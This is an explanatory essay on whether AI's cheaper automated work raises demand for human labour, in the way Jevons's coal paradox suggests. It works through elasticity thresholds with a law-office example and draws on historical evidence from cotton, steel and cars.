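# Does cheaper automated output create more demand for harder human work? The Jevons argument applied to labour and AI

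## The argument and where it comes from

According to the Jevons argument about labour, a machine that saves human work can increase the total amount of work people do. The saving makes the finished product cheaper, so buyers order more of it. If they order enough, the extra orders require more hours of human work than the machine saved. Economists and business leaders now apply the argument to artificial intelligence (AI) in offices, often using lawyers as the example.

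Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a contract: six drafting it, and four checking it, negotiating and advising the client. An office that completes 100 contracts a year uses 1,000 hours. An AI tool then cuts the drafting to one hour, so each contract takes five. If clients still want only 100 contracts, the office needs 500 hours. But at a lower fee, some businesses that used to sign contracts without a lawyer because of the cost may hire one. If orders climb to 240, the office needs 1,200 hours, 200 more than before. Checking, negotiation and advice take 960 of those hours, up from 400.

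Drafting and checking are *tasks*, or single activities, and a *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. AI can take over many of a job's tasks without taking over the whole job, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that this may be the usual outcome. The *price elasticity of demand* measures how strongly clients respond to the lower fee, as the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. Economists call demand elastic when that figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below.

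### Jevons on coal

The argument is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who published *The Coal Question* in 1865. British industry ran on coal, and Jevons feared that the country would lose its lead as mines grew deeper and coal became more expensive. Many of his contemporaries expected better engines to solve the problem. There was plenty of room for improvement, since a good engine of the day delivered only about a sixth of the work that its coal could in theory do. Jevons replied that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

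Jevons used the iron industry to explain the mechanism. The coal an industry burns equals the number of its works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more. Ironmasters build more furnaces, and eventually the increase in their number outweighs the fall in the coal each one burns. In Scotland, coal use per ton of iron had dropped to less than a third of its former level while the industry's total consumption had grown tenfold, so iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the saving in coal, since railways and shipyards would have needed more iron anyway.

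Part of the new demand came from uses that had previously been too expensive. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it stayed out of general use, and so, Jevons remarked, it burned no coal. In less than a century, engineers then increased the work done per unit of coal ten- to fifteenfold, and steam took over jobs that horses or wind had done more cheaply. Jevons made an exception for household heating, which accounted for about a third of coal consumption. He thought most of the coal saved there would be left for later generations.

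Jevons presented his rule for fuel as one instance of a principle he took to be familiar from labour: new machinery throws people out of work for a time, and then demand for the cheaper goods widens employment. His example was seamstresses, who he believed had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived, though he gave no figures. Writers who now apply the "Jevons paradox" to jobs are therefore returning the argument to its original subject. The principle soon had doubters. The economist John A. Hobson pointed out in 1893 that, for a fixed quantity of output, a new machine must displace more labour than it takes to make and run, because otherwise it would save nothing. Any recovery in employment therefore has to come from additional output.

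### Partial rebound and a rise in total use

Economists largely forgot the paradox until the 1970s, when an oil crisis and new rules on fuel efficiency revived interest in it under the name "rebound effect", as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines rebound as

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

where the potential saving is what the efficiency gain would yield if people did not change their behaviour in response. A rebound between 0 and 100% is partial: people use more of the product and take back some of the saving, but total use of the resource still falls. Total use rises only when rebound exceeds 100%. That is the case Jevons described, and energy economists call it backfire.

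In the law office, the potential saving is 500 hours. If clients buy 240 contracts, the office uses 200 hours more than it did at the start, so rebound is 140%. If they buy 150, it uses 750 hours, so it saves 250 hours and rebound is 50%. In the second case, sales have risen by half, but the office needs a quarter less labour. Growing sales are therefore weak evidence for a Jevons effect in labour, which requires total hours to rise.

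In energy, the evidence for a substantial rebound is stronger than the evidence for backfire. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies, most of which put the economy-wide rebound at 50% or more. Stern reports that some recent models produce estimates of about 100%, while estimates in the wider literature range from backfire to savings larger than the potential ones. John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's own forecast for coal "over-strained and exaggerated". Clark and Foster (2001) quote this criticism in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* before defending Jevons's insight about efficiency.

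### What changes when the resource is labour

The argument about coal concerned only the number of tons burned, but applying it to labour raises questions beyond the number of hours worked. An occupation can keep its numbers while its wages fall, and workers who earn less also buy less. Workers may also leave an occupation that has become tedious. And they differ in skill, whereas one ton of coal can usually replace another. A junior lawyer who has spent two years drafting cannot necessarily take over the negotiations that come with a large increase in contracts.

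A more serious problem with the analogy is that extra AI output may not require extra human work. However efficient a steam engine became, it still burned coal, so extra engine work always required some extra fuel. An AI system that drafts contracts, however, may also be able to check them. Jevons himself expected a better engine to increase coal consumption partly at the expense of human labour, because "hand labour will be still further replaced by mechanical labour".

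*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which firms can hire AI as a worker. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, which already counts as elastic, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI did about a third of the work in each case, and people kept their jobs only where firms could grow enough to employ both. The exact numbers are specific to the model, but the general lesson is that demand may have to respond much more strongly to protect jobs when machines can also fill the new positions.

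Much then depends on whether AI and human work are complements or substitutes. Two tasks are *complements* if more of one raises the value of the other, and *substitutes* if one can stand in for the other. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, give an anaesthetist's monitoring equipment as an example of a complement to human skill, and translation software at a public event as a substitute for it. They also work through the case of a firm that produces reports from software (A) and analysts' time (H), with output

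Y = (0.5·A^ρ + 0.5·H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The firm begins with 10 units of each input and produces 10 reports. The software then becomes twice as effective. Output rises to only 13.3 if the inputs are strong complements (ρ = −1), because the supply of analysts' time limits it, and to 14.8 if they are close substitutes (ρ = 0.8).

The same formula shows how much output an employer gains by hiring. Before the upgrade, one more unit of analysts' time adds about half a report, whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. After the upgrade, it adds roughly 0.89 of a report if they are complements and 0.54 if they are substitutes. The employer therefore has a good reason to hire another analyst if the inputs are complements, provided that customers want the extra reports and the price does not fall too far. If the inputs are substitutes, the reason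 is slight.

Studies of AI and employment often rank occupations by *exposure*, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up or perform. AI may mostly help workers with these tasks or mostly take the tasks over, so a high score is not a forecast of job loss. Exposure is also hard to measure. Steele and Cruz compared six sets of estimates and found that they differed markedly.

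### Two separate claims

People who invoke Jevons for AI usually mean both that total labour does not fall and that the remaining labour is harder and more valuable. Either can be true without the other. When the law office handles 150 contracts, total hours fall from 1,000 to 750, but the hours of checking, negotiation and advice rise from 400 to 600. The office has fewer lawyers, and their work is more demanding.

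Cheaper automated output can also create demand for easier human work. Suppose AI took over the legal judgement and left people to collect signatures and chase missing documents. Orders might grow enough to employ more staff than before, in work that needs less training. In a similar example from Steele and Cruz, satellite navigation opened driving for hire to more people by lowering the skill required.

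Total labour holds up only if employers pass enough of the saving on to buyers, demand grows by more than the saving in labour per unit, and people do enough of the additional work. These conditions don't determine what kind of work people do. For the remaining work to become harder and more valuable, the machine has to take the easier tasks and leave people the tasks that complement it. Those tasks must also require *expertise*, meaning trained ability that earns a wage premium because workers without it cannot do the job. A lawyer whose day fills with difficult negotiations has harder work either way, but the pay rises only if few others can do it. Employers must also keep the remaining tasks together in a job worth having. The often-told story of bank tellers and cash machines depends on this last condition.

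### The argument applied to AI

One prominent use of the phrase "Jevons paradox" in the AI boom was about demand for AI rather than jobs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and apparently cheap AI model, and technology shares came under pressure because investors feared that demand for chips would collapse. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would soar as it became more efficient (Bloom, 2026, *Jevons Paradox*). In Nadella's version AI takes the place of coal, so his prediction could be right whether employment rose, fell or stayed the same.

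Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, extended the idea to office work in his December 2025 essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*. He argues that small companies leave much useful work undone because they cannot afford it. A ten-person services firm, for example, never commissions its own software, and contracts go unreviewed. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, make such projects cheap enough to try, and Levie expects demand for many kinds of work to rise 10 or 100 times. He thinks people will keep their jobs because someone still has to supervise the agents, give them context and combine their output into something useful. He had made the same case a few months earlier in Every's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on why AI agents won't take your job*, where he described jobs as a "collection of tasks" that require judgement.

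Levie's main historical evidence is marketing. By his estimate, which he got from an AI model, the United States had a few hundred thousand marketing jobs in the 1970s and has a few million now, even though software has made each marketer far more productive. He attributes the growth to that efficiency, but comparing two dates cannot establish the cause, because the whole economy grew over the same fifty years. He ends by predicting that most AI "tokens", the units of text that a model processes, will go to work that nobody does today. That could happen with very few extra hours of human work. His case for more employment depends on his premise that AI needs people to complete the workflow, which he based on how AI performed in late 2025.

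Levie has a commercial stake in the outcome, since Box sells software that companies use to store and manage documents. *Aaron Levie – CEO of Box*, a summary of a later interview, attributes the company's accelerating growth to AI and presents agents as the future main users of business software.

*The Efficiency Paradox*, software engineer Addy Osmani's reply to Levie, comes closer to the claim about harder work. Osmani argues that once software is cheap to produce, the bottleneck moves from "can we build this?" to "should we build this?", and that the second question calls for different skills. It remains open whether the people who used to build software will be the ones deciding what should be built.

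Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, makes the blunter prediction that cheaper professional work will increase the number of both firms and workers in fields such as law and consulting (*The Jevons Employment Effect From AI*, 28 April 2026). He attaches no condition about elasticity or about what AI can do. His chart of the effect is labelled "Illustration", and his other two charts show falling unemployment among young workers and record numbers of new businesses, which many things besides AI could explain. Apollo published the note on the website where it markets its investment products, so it has an interest in investors' confidence.

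Slok returned to the theme in Apollo's *Excel and Jevons Paradox* (2026), noting that the number of accountants grew after spreadsheets made financial analysis cheap. A month later, in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* (2026), he made the same argument using medical scans, whose cost had fallen by 70% while radiologists' employment and pay rose.

Slok's April note soon drew doubts. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, a Fortune article on the note, Angelo (2026) observes that steam power made new kinds of production possible. Cheaper legal memos and financial models may not do the same if most of the clients who want them already have them. Angelo adds that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while accountancy as a whole grew, and that the gains went to a smaller group of highly trained accountants. Slok's Excel example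 counts only accountants, so it omits the bookkeepers.

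## How far demand must grow for employment to hold

When AI halves the hours each contract takes, the law office in the earlier example needs twice as many contracts to keep its staff fully occupied. The number it gets depends on how far the fee falls and how strongly clients respond. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out this relation for a single industry in three equations.

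### The condition for a single industry

Output q is the number of hours worked, L, multiplied by output per hour, A:

q = A·L

Competition pushes the price p down to the labour cost of one unit, which is the hourly wage w divided by output per hour:

p = w/A

At that price buyers want a quantity D(p). The industry produces what it sells, so D(p) = A·L, and the hours it needs are

L = D(p)/A

Higher productivity (A) has two opposing effects on labour (L). Each unit takes less labour to produce, but the price also falls, so buyers want more units. Suppose output per hour rises by 1% while the wage stays the same. The price falls by about 1% and buyers take about ε% more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit needs about 1% less labour, so total hours change by about ε − 1 per cent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

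The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 because wages are the only cost in this model. All spending goes to wages, so total hours equal total spending divided by the hourly wage. At an elasticity of 1, the larger quantity offsets the lower price, so spending and hours stay the same.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Later, each worker can make ten a day. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. To keep all ten workers, it has to sell 100 calculators a day.

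In this derivation, Bessen assumes that incomes stay constant, that the industry is a small part of the economy, and that the technology makes workers more productive without replacing them altogether. Bessen notes that if a machine does the whole job, demand for the product no longer affects employment in that job.

### The contract at half the price

Suppose the law office pays $100 an hour, so its ten-hour contract costs $1,000. When AI cuts the work to five hours, one of drafting and four of judgement (checking, negotiating and advising), the price falls to $500.

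Elasticity describes small changes in price, and a halving is a large one. The usual way to handle this is to apply the same elasticity to each small step of the price cut and compound the results. Orders then grow by a factor of (old price ÷ new price)^ε, which is 2^ε here. An elasticity of 1 therefore means that a 50% price cut doubles orders. It does not mean that they rise by 50%. Starting from 100 contracts and 1,000 hours, the office ends up as follows:

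| Elasticity | Contracts | Drafting hours | Judgement hours | Total hours | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | – |
| 0.5 | 141 | 141 | 566 | 707 | −29% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 283 | 1,131 | 1,414 | +41% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the office loses 29% of its total hours but spends 41% more time on judgement. Each contract still needs four hours of judgement, so any growth in orders adds to that work. Drafting hours return to 600 only if orders grow sixfold, which requires an elasticity of about 2.6. Demand therefore has to grow much less to increase the amount of harder work than to keep employment stable.

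The threshold is the same whatever the size of the productivity gain, but a larger gain magnifies the rise or fall in employment, so Bessen argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster where demand is elastic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains from AI at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. If output per hour rose by 30%, total hours would fall by 12% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 14% at 1.5. The gain across a whole job could be smaller than those ranges, which come from studies of individual tasks. However, AI has improved since the report was published in February 2026, so gains may now be larger.

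Employment can also fall because firms hire fewer people. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, 21.6 fewer people had work when the elasticity was 1.5. Reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of them and layoffs for 8.6. Firms laid off 22 workers per run, but the loss from layoffs was smaller because most of those workers later found work again.

### Costs other than labour

In practice, buyers' money also pays for rent, insurance, software and profit. A saving in labour then lowers the price by a smaller percentage than it lowers the hours, and demand has to respond more strongly to make up the difference. The elasticity at which total hours stay the same is

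break-even ε = ln(old hours per unit ÷ new hours per unit) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

Suppose each contract also carries $1,000 of other costs, which AI leaves unchanged. The price then falls by only a quarter, from $2,000 to $1,500, while the hours per contract still halve. The office still needs 200 orders to keep total hours unchanged, which now requires an elasticity of about 2.4. With an elasticity of 1.5, hours fall by 23%, whereas they rose by 41% when labour was the only cost.

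For a small productivity gain, the threshold is 1 divided by labour's share of the price. That share starts at half, so the threshold is 2. Once AI has cut wages to $500 of a $1,500 price, labour's share is a third and the threshold for a further small gain is 3. The threshold for the whole change is 2.4. Industries in which wages are a small part of the price therefore need customers who respond very strongly to price if employment is to hold, even if AI transforms the work.

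AI also costs money to run. If it adds $200 to each contract and there are no other costs, the price falls to $700 and the break-even elasticity is about 1.9. If each contract also includes the $1,000 of other costs, the price falls only from $2,000 to $1,700, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 4.3.

An AI system that costs only slightly less than the human drafter is worse for employment than a much cheaper one. If the system costs $450 a contract, the office still adopts it because it replaces $500 of labour, but the price falls only to $950. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 13.5 to restore the lost hours. More generally, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) explain in *Tasks At Work* that a small cost advantage can shift a great deal of work from people to machines while hardly improving productivity. They distinguish such automation from technology that makes workers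 better at tasks they keep, as a better drill does. Bessen's A fits the drill better than a system that takes over the drafting.

Whether AI's cost per contract falls over time depends on which system the office uses. SnipVote's *Jevons Paradox in AI* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of an online analysis, reports that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, while the cost of running the newest models at their highest effort rises 3- to 18-fold a year. The threshold would therefore drift back towards 1 for an office that keeps using adequate drafting software, but it might not for an office that pays for the newest model on every contract.

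### Who keeps the saving

*Pass-through* is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. If the office passes on half of its $500 saving, the fee falls to $750, and the break-even elasticity is again about 2.4. If it passes on nothing, clients have no reason to order more, and hours fall by half no matter how price-sensitive they are.

Some large clients suspect that law firms are keeping much of the gain from AI. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have asked their outside lawyers why bills are not falling if AI makes the work faster, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). In the Swedish business publication Realtid, Colliander's *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (2026) reports that in-house lawyers also want the savings taken off their bills, while firms keep raising their hourly rates.

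Pass-through can be high even when the hourly rate rises. At $120 an hour, a 20% increase, five hours cost $600, so a client would still pay 40% less for the contract. The office would have to double its rate to keep the whole saving. The complaints also come from buyers who are bargaining for lower fees, and their bargaining may increase pass-through. In Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), leading general counsel, the heads of companies' legal departments, warn that firms risk losing work if they do not share the savings.

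Lower fees can also fail to reach the person who decides how much to buy. A patient who pays a fixed $30 for each scan has no new reason to ask for one when the hospital's cost falls, even if the insurer pays less.

Market power raises the threshold only if it changes how much of the saving a firm passes on. A firm that always adds 50% to its costs would charge $1,500 for the contract before AI and $750 afterwards. The price still halves, so the threshold stays at 1. But a firm with few competitors often earns more by letting its margin widen. Suppose a town has only one law office, nobody there will pay more than $2,000 for a contract, and every $5 off the price brings in one more order. With costs of $1,000 per contract, the office makes the most profit by charging $1,500 and selling 100 contracts. When its costs fall to $500, the most profitable price is $1,250, which brings 150 orders.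 Clients receive half of the saving, and total hours fall from 1,000 to 750, even though demand at the starting price had an elasticity of 3, which would seem to satisfy Bessen's condition.

Individual workers can have market power too. Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that freelancers on an online labour platform earned well above their costs, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs. Searching took buyers time and effort, and they did not regard the workers as interchangeable. If AI lets such a freelancer finish a job twice as fast, the freelancer need not halve the price.

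### When judgement is scarce

So far the hourly wage has stayed at $100. But if orders double, the office needs twice as many hours of judgement, and few people may be able to supply them. If their pay has to rise to $125 an hour to attract enough of them, the contract costs $600 and the break-even elasticity is about 1.4. Higher pay for the remaining work limits the fall in price, so demand must respond more strongly to price for total employment to hold.

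In the extreme case, nobody can add to the existing 400 hours of judgement. Judgement is then a *bottleneck task*, one that people still do and that limits how much finished output the other tasks can yield. The office can still complete only 100 contracts, and clients are still willing to pay $1,000 for each. After $100 for the hour of drafting, $900 remains for four hours of judgement. If competition for these lawyers forces the office to pay them all of it, they earn $225 an hour. Total hours fall by half, to 500, however elastic demand is. Judgement remains scarce and far more valuable than before until drafters or newcomers learn to do it.

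### When the demand curve shifts

Elasticity measures how much the quantity buyers order changes with the price, along a given demand curve. AI may also shift the whole curve, so that clients order more at every price. Faster delivery, better contracts or new products could have that effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, the office would return to 1,000 hours of work if such a shift added 41% to orders on top of the response to the lower fee.

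New uses that appear because a product gets cheaper are part of its existing demand curve rather than a shift in it. In an example Bessen takes from the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, when stone becomes cheaper, people start to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs and people have many different uses for it, and elasticity tends to decline as those needs are met. A wholly new product shifts the curve itself and is much harder to predict.

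In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, the legal scholar Cheng-chi (Kirin) Chang (2026) applies both kinds of growth to law. Chang argues that cheaper services bring in people who could not afford a lawyer. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems, but that figure measures need, and demand also requires the ability to pay. A household that cannot afford $1,000 for a contract dispute may not be able to afford $500 either, in which case its problem adds nothing to lawyers' hours unless someone else pays.

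Chang also expects standards of thoroughness to rise, so that lawyers use some of the time saved to do better work instead of lowering fees. If the office put three of its five saved hours back into each contract, the contract would take eight hours and cost $800. At an elasticity of 0.5, total hours would then fall by 11% instead of 29%, and by even less if the better quality led clients to order more. Chang suggests that cheaper compliance may also encourage governments to regulate more, which would create more legal work at any given fee.

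Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 company executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that gains in labour productivity came mainly through innovation and demand. This also looks more like a shift in demand than a response to price cuts. On balance, the companies still expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. If they are right, demand will not grow quite enough to offset the labour saved.

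The demand curve can also shift inwards. Birjandi and Zadeh argue in the online publication ProMarket that AI is likely to reduce overall demand for economic consultants and move some of the work in-house to their clients. Law firms face similar competition. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) compares reports from two legal software companies. Clio says that AI is raising billable hours, while Everlaw says that in-house teams use AI to spend less on outside lawyers. Both can be true, because some firms may gain hours while others lose them. At an elasticity of 1.5, the office in the example would lose its entire gain in hours if its orders fell by 29% at every price. Its former clients' own staff would work some of those hours, so a fall at law firms could overstate the loss to the profession.

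### Estimates for professional services

Economists know much more about the elasticity of demand for tinned tomatoes than for legal advice. Supermarkets have shared their checkout scanner data with researchers, as the technology site Silicon Canals points out, but no equivalent data exist for legal services, software engineering, accounting, graphic design or marketing. Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data closer to real time, according to the magazine The Argument.

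Even with good records, it is difficult to measure how demand responds to price, because prices and sales often change together for other reasons. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (January 2026) described an unprecedented surge in demand. If fees were rising at the same time, the demand curve had shifted, and the surge can't show how many more contracts clients would buy at half the price. To estimate that, researchers need a change in fees unrelated to clients' needs, such as one caused by an AI tool that reaches some offices before others.

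For law, the available figures are old or rough. Economists have studied the question since at least 1975, when Mabry published *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services*. *The Question Every Lawyer Should Be Asking*, on the legal website Terms.Law, puts the elasticity for legal services as a whole at around 0.4. If that figure applied to the contract in the example, total hours would fall by 34% and judgement hours would rise by 32%. But a single number for everything from divorces to mergers is a poor guide to any one service. It may also miss the work that legal work creates for other lawyers, since if cheaper lawsuits lead more people to sue, the people they sue need lawyers too.

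Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, had better data, on lawyers' fees and advertising in 17 US metropolitan areas. They estimated how advertising affected the demand elasticity facing individual firms for three routine services. An individual firm's elasticity is usually much higher than the whole market's, because a firm that cuts its fee also attracts its rivals' clients. Employment across the profession depends on the market's elasticity, since clients who switch firms only move work from one firm to another.

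The same caution applies to research on firms that adopt AI, because a firm that grew by adopting it before its competitors would lose some of that growth once they caught up. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) divides the change in an adopting firm's demand for labour into a productivity effect across the firm and changes in the tasks of each type of worker. In the contract example with an elasticity of 0.5, the productivity effect would be a 41% rise in orders, which raises the need for every type of worker. The task change would be an 83% cut in drafting time per contract, with no change in the time spent on judgement.

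Freelance platforms keep richer records because they log both offers and hires. In *The value of online gig economy platforms*, Stanton and Thomas model how buyers decide when to post a job and which applicant to hire, given the hourly wage each applicant asks for. Their data cover short remote jobs from the start of 2008 to mid-2010, long before generative AI. Those buyers' response to wages is weak evidence of how many more contracts or audits companies would commission today.

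The nearest current estimates for software measure the elasticity of demand for AI itself, not for programmers' work. Prices for AI tokens fell by 43% while use grew 11.1-fold, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*). If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 4.3. The analysis that SnipVote summarises puts the short-run figure just above 1. Much of the gap could come from better models and new customers, which would have increased use even at the old price.

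## Cotton, steel and cars: employment as demand filled up

Manufacturing has long records of output and employment, which legal services lack. Bessen assembled them for three US industries (cotton textiles, steel and cars) and found that jobs in each grew alongside productivity for decades before declining. In cotton, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as many hours of work (100 ÷ 30).

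Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, and employment fell. Mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, employment in steelmaking fell from more than 500,000 production workers to 100,000. Economists call this rise and fall in employment an inverted U. Employment in car-making peaked almost a century after employment in textiles.

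### Many uses at different prices

Bessen attributes both halves of the curve to demand becoming less elastic as needs are met. Households buy a first set of clothes even when cloth is expensive, but most buy curtains only when it is cheap.

In the model, buyers purchase cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price, p. If F(p) is the share of all possible uses, measured in yards, that are worth less than p, then demand as a share of its maximum is

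D(p) = 1 − F(p)

and its price elasticity is

ε = p·f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

where f(p) is the density of uses worth almost exactly the current price, the ones that a small price cut would add. At a high price few people buy, so 1 − F(p) is small and the added uses are large relative to existing sales. At a low price nearly every use is already in the total. Bessen proves that, for several common distributions of value, elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

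Suppose a town has possible uses for 1,000 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. Weavers earn $10 an hour, and the price covers only their wages. As they get faster, the following happens:

| Price per yard | Yards woven per hour | Yards bought | Elasticity | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1.25 | 200 | 4 | 160 |
| $5 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 250 |
| $2 | 5 | 800 | 0.25 | 160 |
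| $1 | 10 | 900 | 0.11 | 90 |

Faster weaving adds 90 hours of work as the price falls from $8 to $5, then removes 90 hours as the price falls from $5 to $2. The technology has the same effect on each yard throughout, so the reversal comes only from the change in unmet need.

For the real industries, Bessen assumed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of highly valued uses, and fitted it to consumption per person. The fitted curves give these elasticities:

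| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The elasticity of demand in all three industries began well above the threshold of 1 and ended far below it. With an elasticity of 0.02, halving the price of cloth would raise sales by little more than 1%, so higher sales would bring back very little of the labour saved.

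The speed of cost cuts also matters in this model. Cotton took more than a century to move along the whole curve. Bessen limits his conclusions about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because rapid cost cuts could satisfy demand for financial, health and other services even if it is highly elastic today. An occupation could then grow and shrink within a single career.

### Price, income and trade

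Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, he estimates them from a curve for each industry with one explanatory variable, output per hour, which stands in for the price relative to wages. That variable alone accounts for at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person, but the estimates are not based on observing how buyers responded to a price change while everything else stayed the same.

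That fit alone can't establish that cheaper production caused the growth in consumption, because output per hour, incomes and the size of cities all rose fairly steadily for generations. As a check, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the equation. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.97 for textiles, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for cars. He takes this as some assurance that demand feeding back into productivity does not distort his predictions much. But it also means that, for cloth and steel, the date predicts consumption almost as well as productivity does.

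The economic historian Robert Zevin had earlier guessed that the elasticity for cotton cloth started at about 2.5, close to Bessen's 2.13. But he attributed the early boom mainly to population growth in the American West, helped by higher incomes, urbanisation and cheaper transport. Bessen's estimates are per person, so population growth does not inflate them, but the other influences might.

Rising income is the main rival explanation. Households spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities as they get richer, which could account for the late decline in textile jobs. Rising income explains less well why Americans bought so much more cloth in the nineteenth century. The economist Kiminori Matsuyama proposed a version that can produce both the early growth and the late decline, in which families buy their fill of one good before moving on to the next.

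Bessen objects that growth in each industry followed a particular innovation: the power loom in cotton (which reached US mills in 1814), the Bessemer process in steel (adopted in 1856) and Henry Ford's assembly line in cars (1913). Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the real price of cloth fell roughly a thousandfold. These facts make it hard to explain the growth without price, but they don't measure how much price contributed. In Bessen's simplest equation, a higher wage and a lower price have the same effect, because demand depends on how long someone must work to buy a yard of cloth.

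Trade explains part of the later job losses. Bessen ends his estimates in 1995 for textiles and 1982 for steel because by then Americans were buying a lot of foreign cloth as finished clothes and foreign steel inside imported machinery. His measure of consumption doesn't count either. After those dates, employment fell below the model's predictions. But most of the decline since the 1950s came before then, and Bessen attributes it to technology and changing demand.

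These industries also took customers from older ones. US production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people switched to cars. Employment figures for car-making leave out the carriage makers who lost their jobs, so they overstate the gain to workers as a whole.

### What happened to the weavers

Weaving also shows that the number of jobs can be a poor guide to how well the workers fare. In late eighteenth-century Britain, spinning machines made yarn cheap, which raised demand for the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth. Weaving had become the bottleneck, and weavers were well paid and set their own hours. The power loom later automated weaving too.

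Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). The weavers' real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling. Yet Britain had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers in 1820, and the number of weavers did not fall until the 1830s. The factories grew too slowly to hire many of them, Lancashire offered little other work, and many weavers disliked factory conditions. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note that the power-loom workers who eventually displaced the weavers were fewer, earned less than the weavers had, and worked in dangerous conditions.

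The longer American record is more favourable. A US weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one in 1802, and tended seven or eight power looms instead of a single handloom. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, reconstructs how the job changed. The first power looms took over the repeated work of raising and lowering the lengthwise threads, sending the shuttle between them and beating each new thread into place. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken yarn and free stuck shuttles while watching the other looms. Novices worked slowly and noticed faults late, so they might keep a loom running only 20% of the time.

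In 1842 the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, gave each weaver three looms instead of two. Weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the machines by about 15% and took around a year and a half to return to the old speed. At the Lawrence Company, one of these mills, the number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 in 1835 to 3.4 in 1855 with largely the same machines. Bessen attributes most of the resulting growth in output per weaver to skills learned on the job.

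Some historians see the extra looms as exploitation that simply made the weavers work harder. Bessen replies that the mill he studied kept paying the same rate per piece for several months after the change. Weavers had the most to gain from extra effort in those months, but output per loom fell and recovered only after they had time to learn. His detailed evidence comes from one room of 144 looms. The weavers may well have become both more skilled and more tired.

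Weavers waited a long time for higher pay. By January 1843 the mill had cut the piece rate by 28%, so a weaver who ran three looms as well as she had run two would have earned only about 8% more (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08). The hourly wage in 1855 was 9.6% higher than in 1835, although output per hour had grown by more than three-quarters. Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) reports that weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers late in the century. He argues that factory pay stagnated until skills and training became standardised. Until then, skills learned at one mill were worth little at another, so rival employers had no reason to pay more for them.

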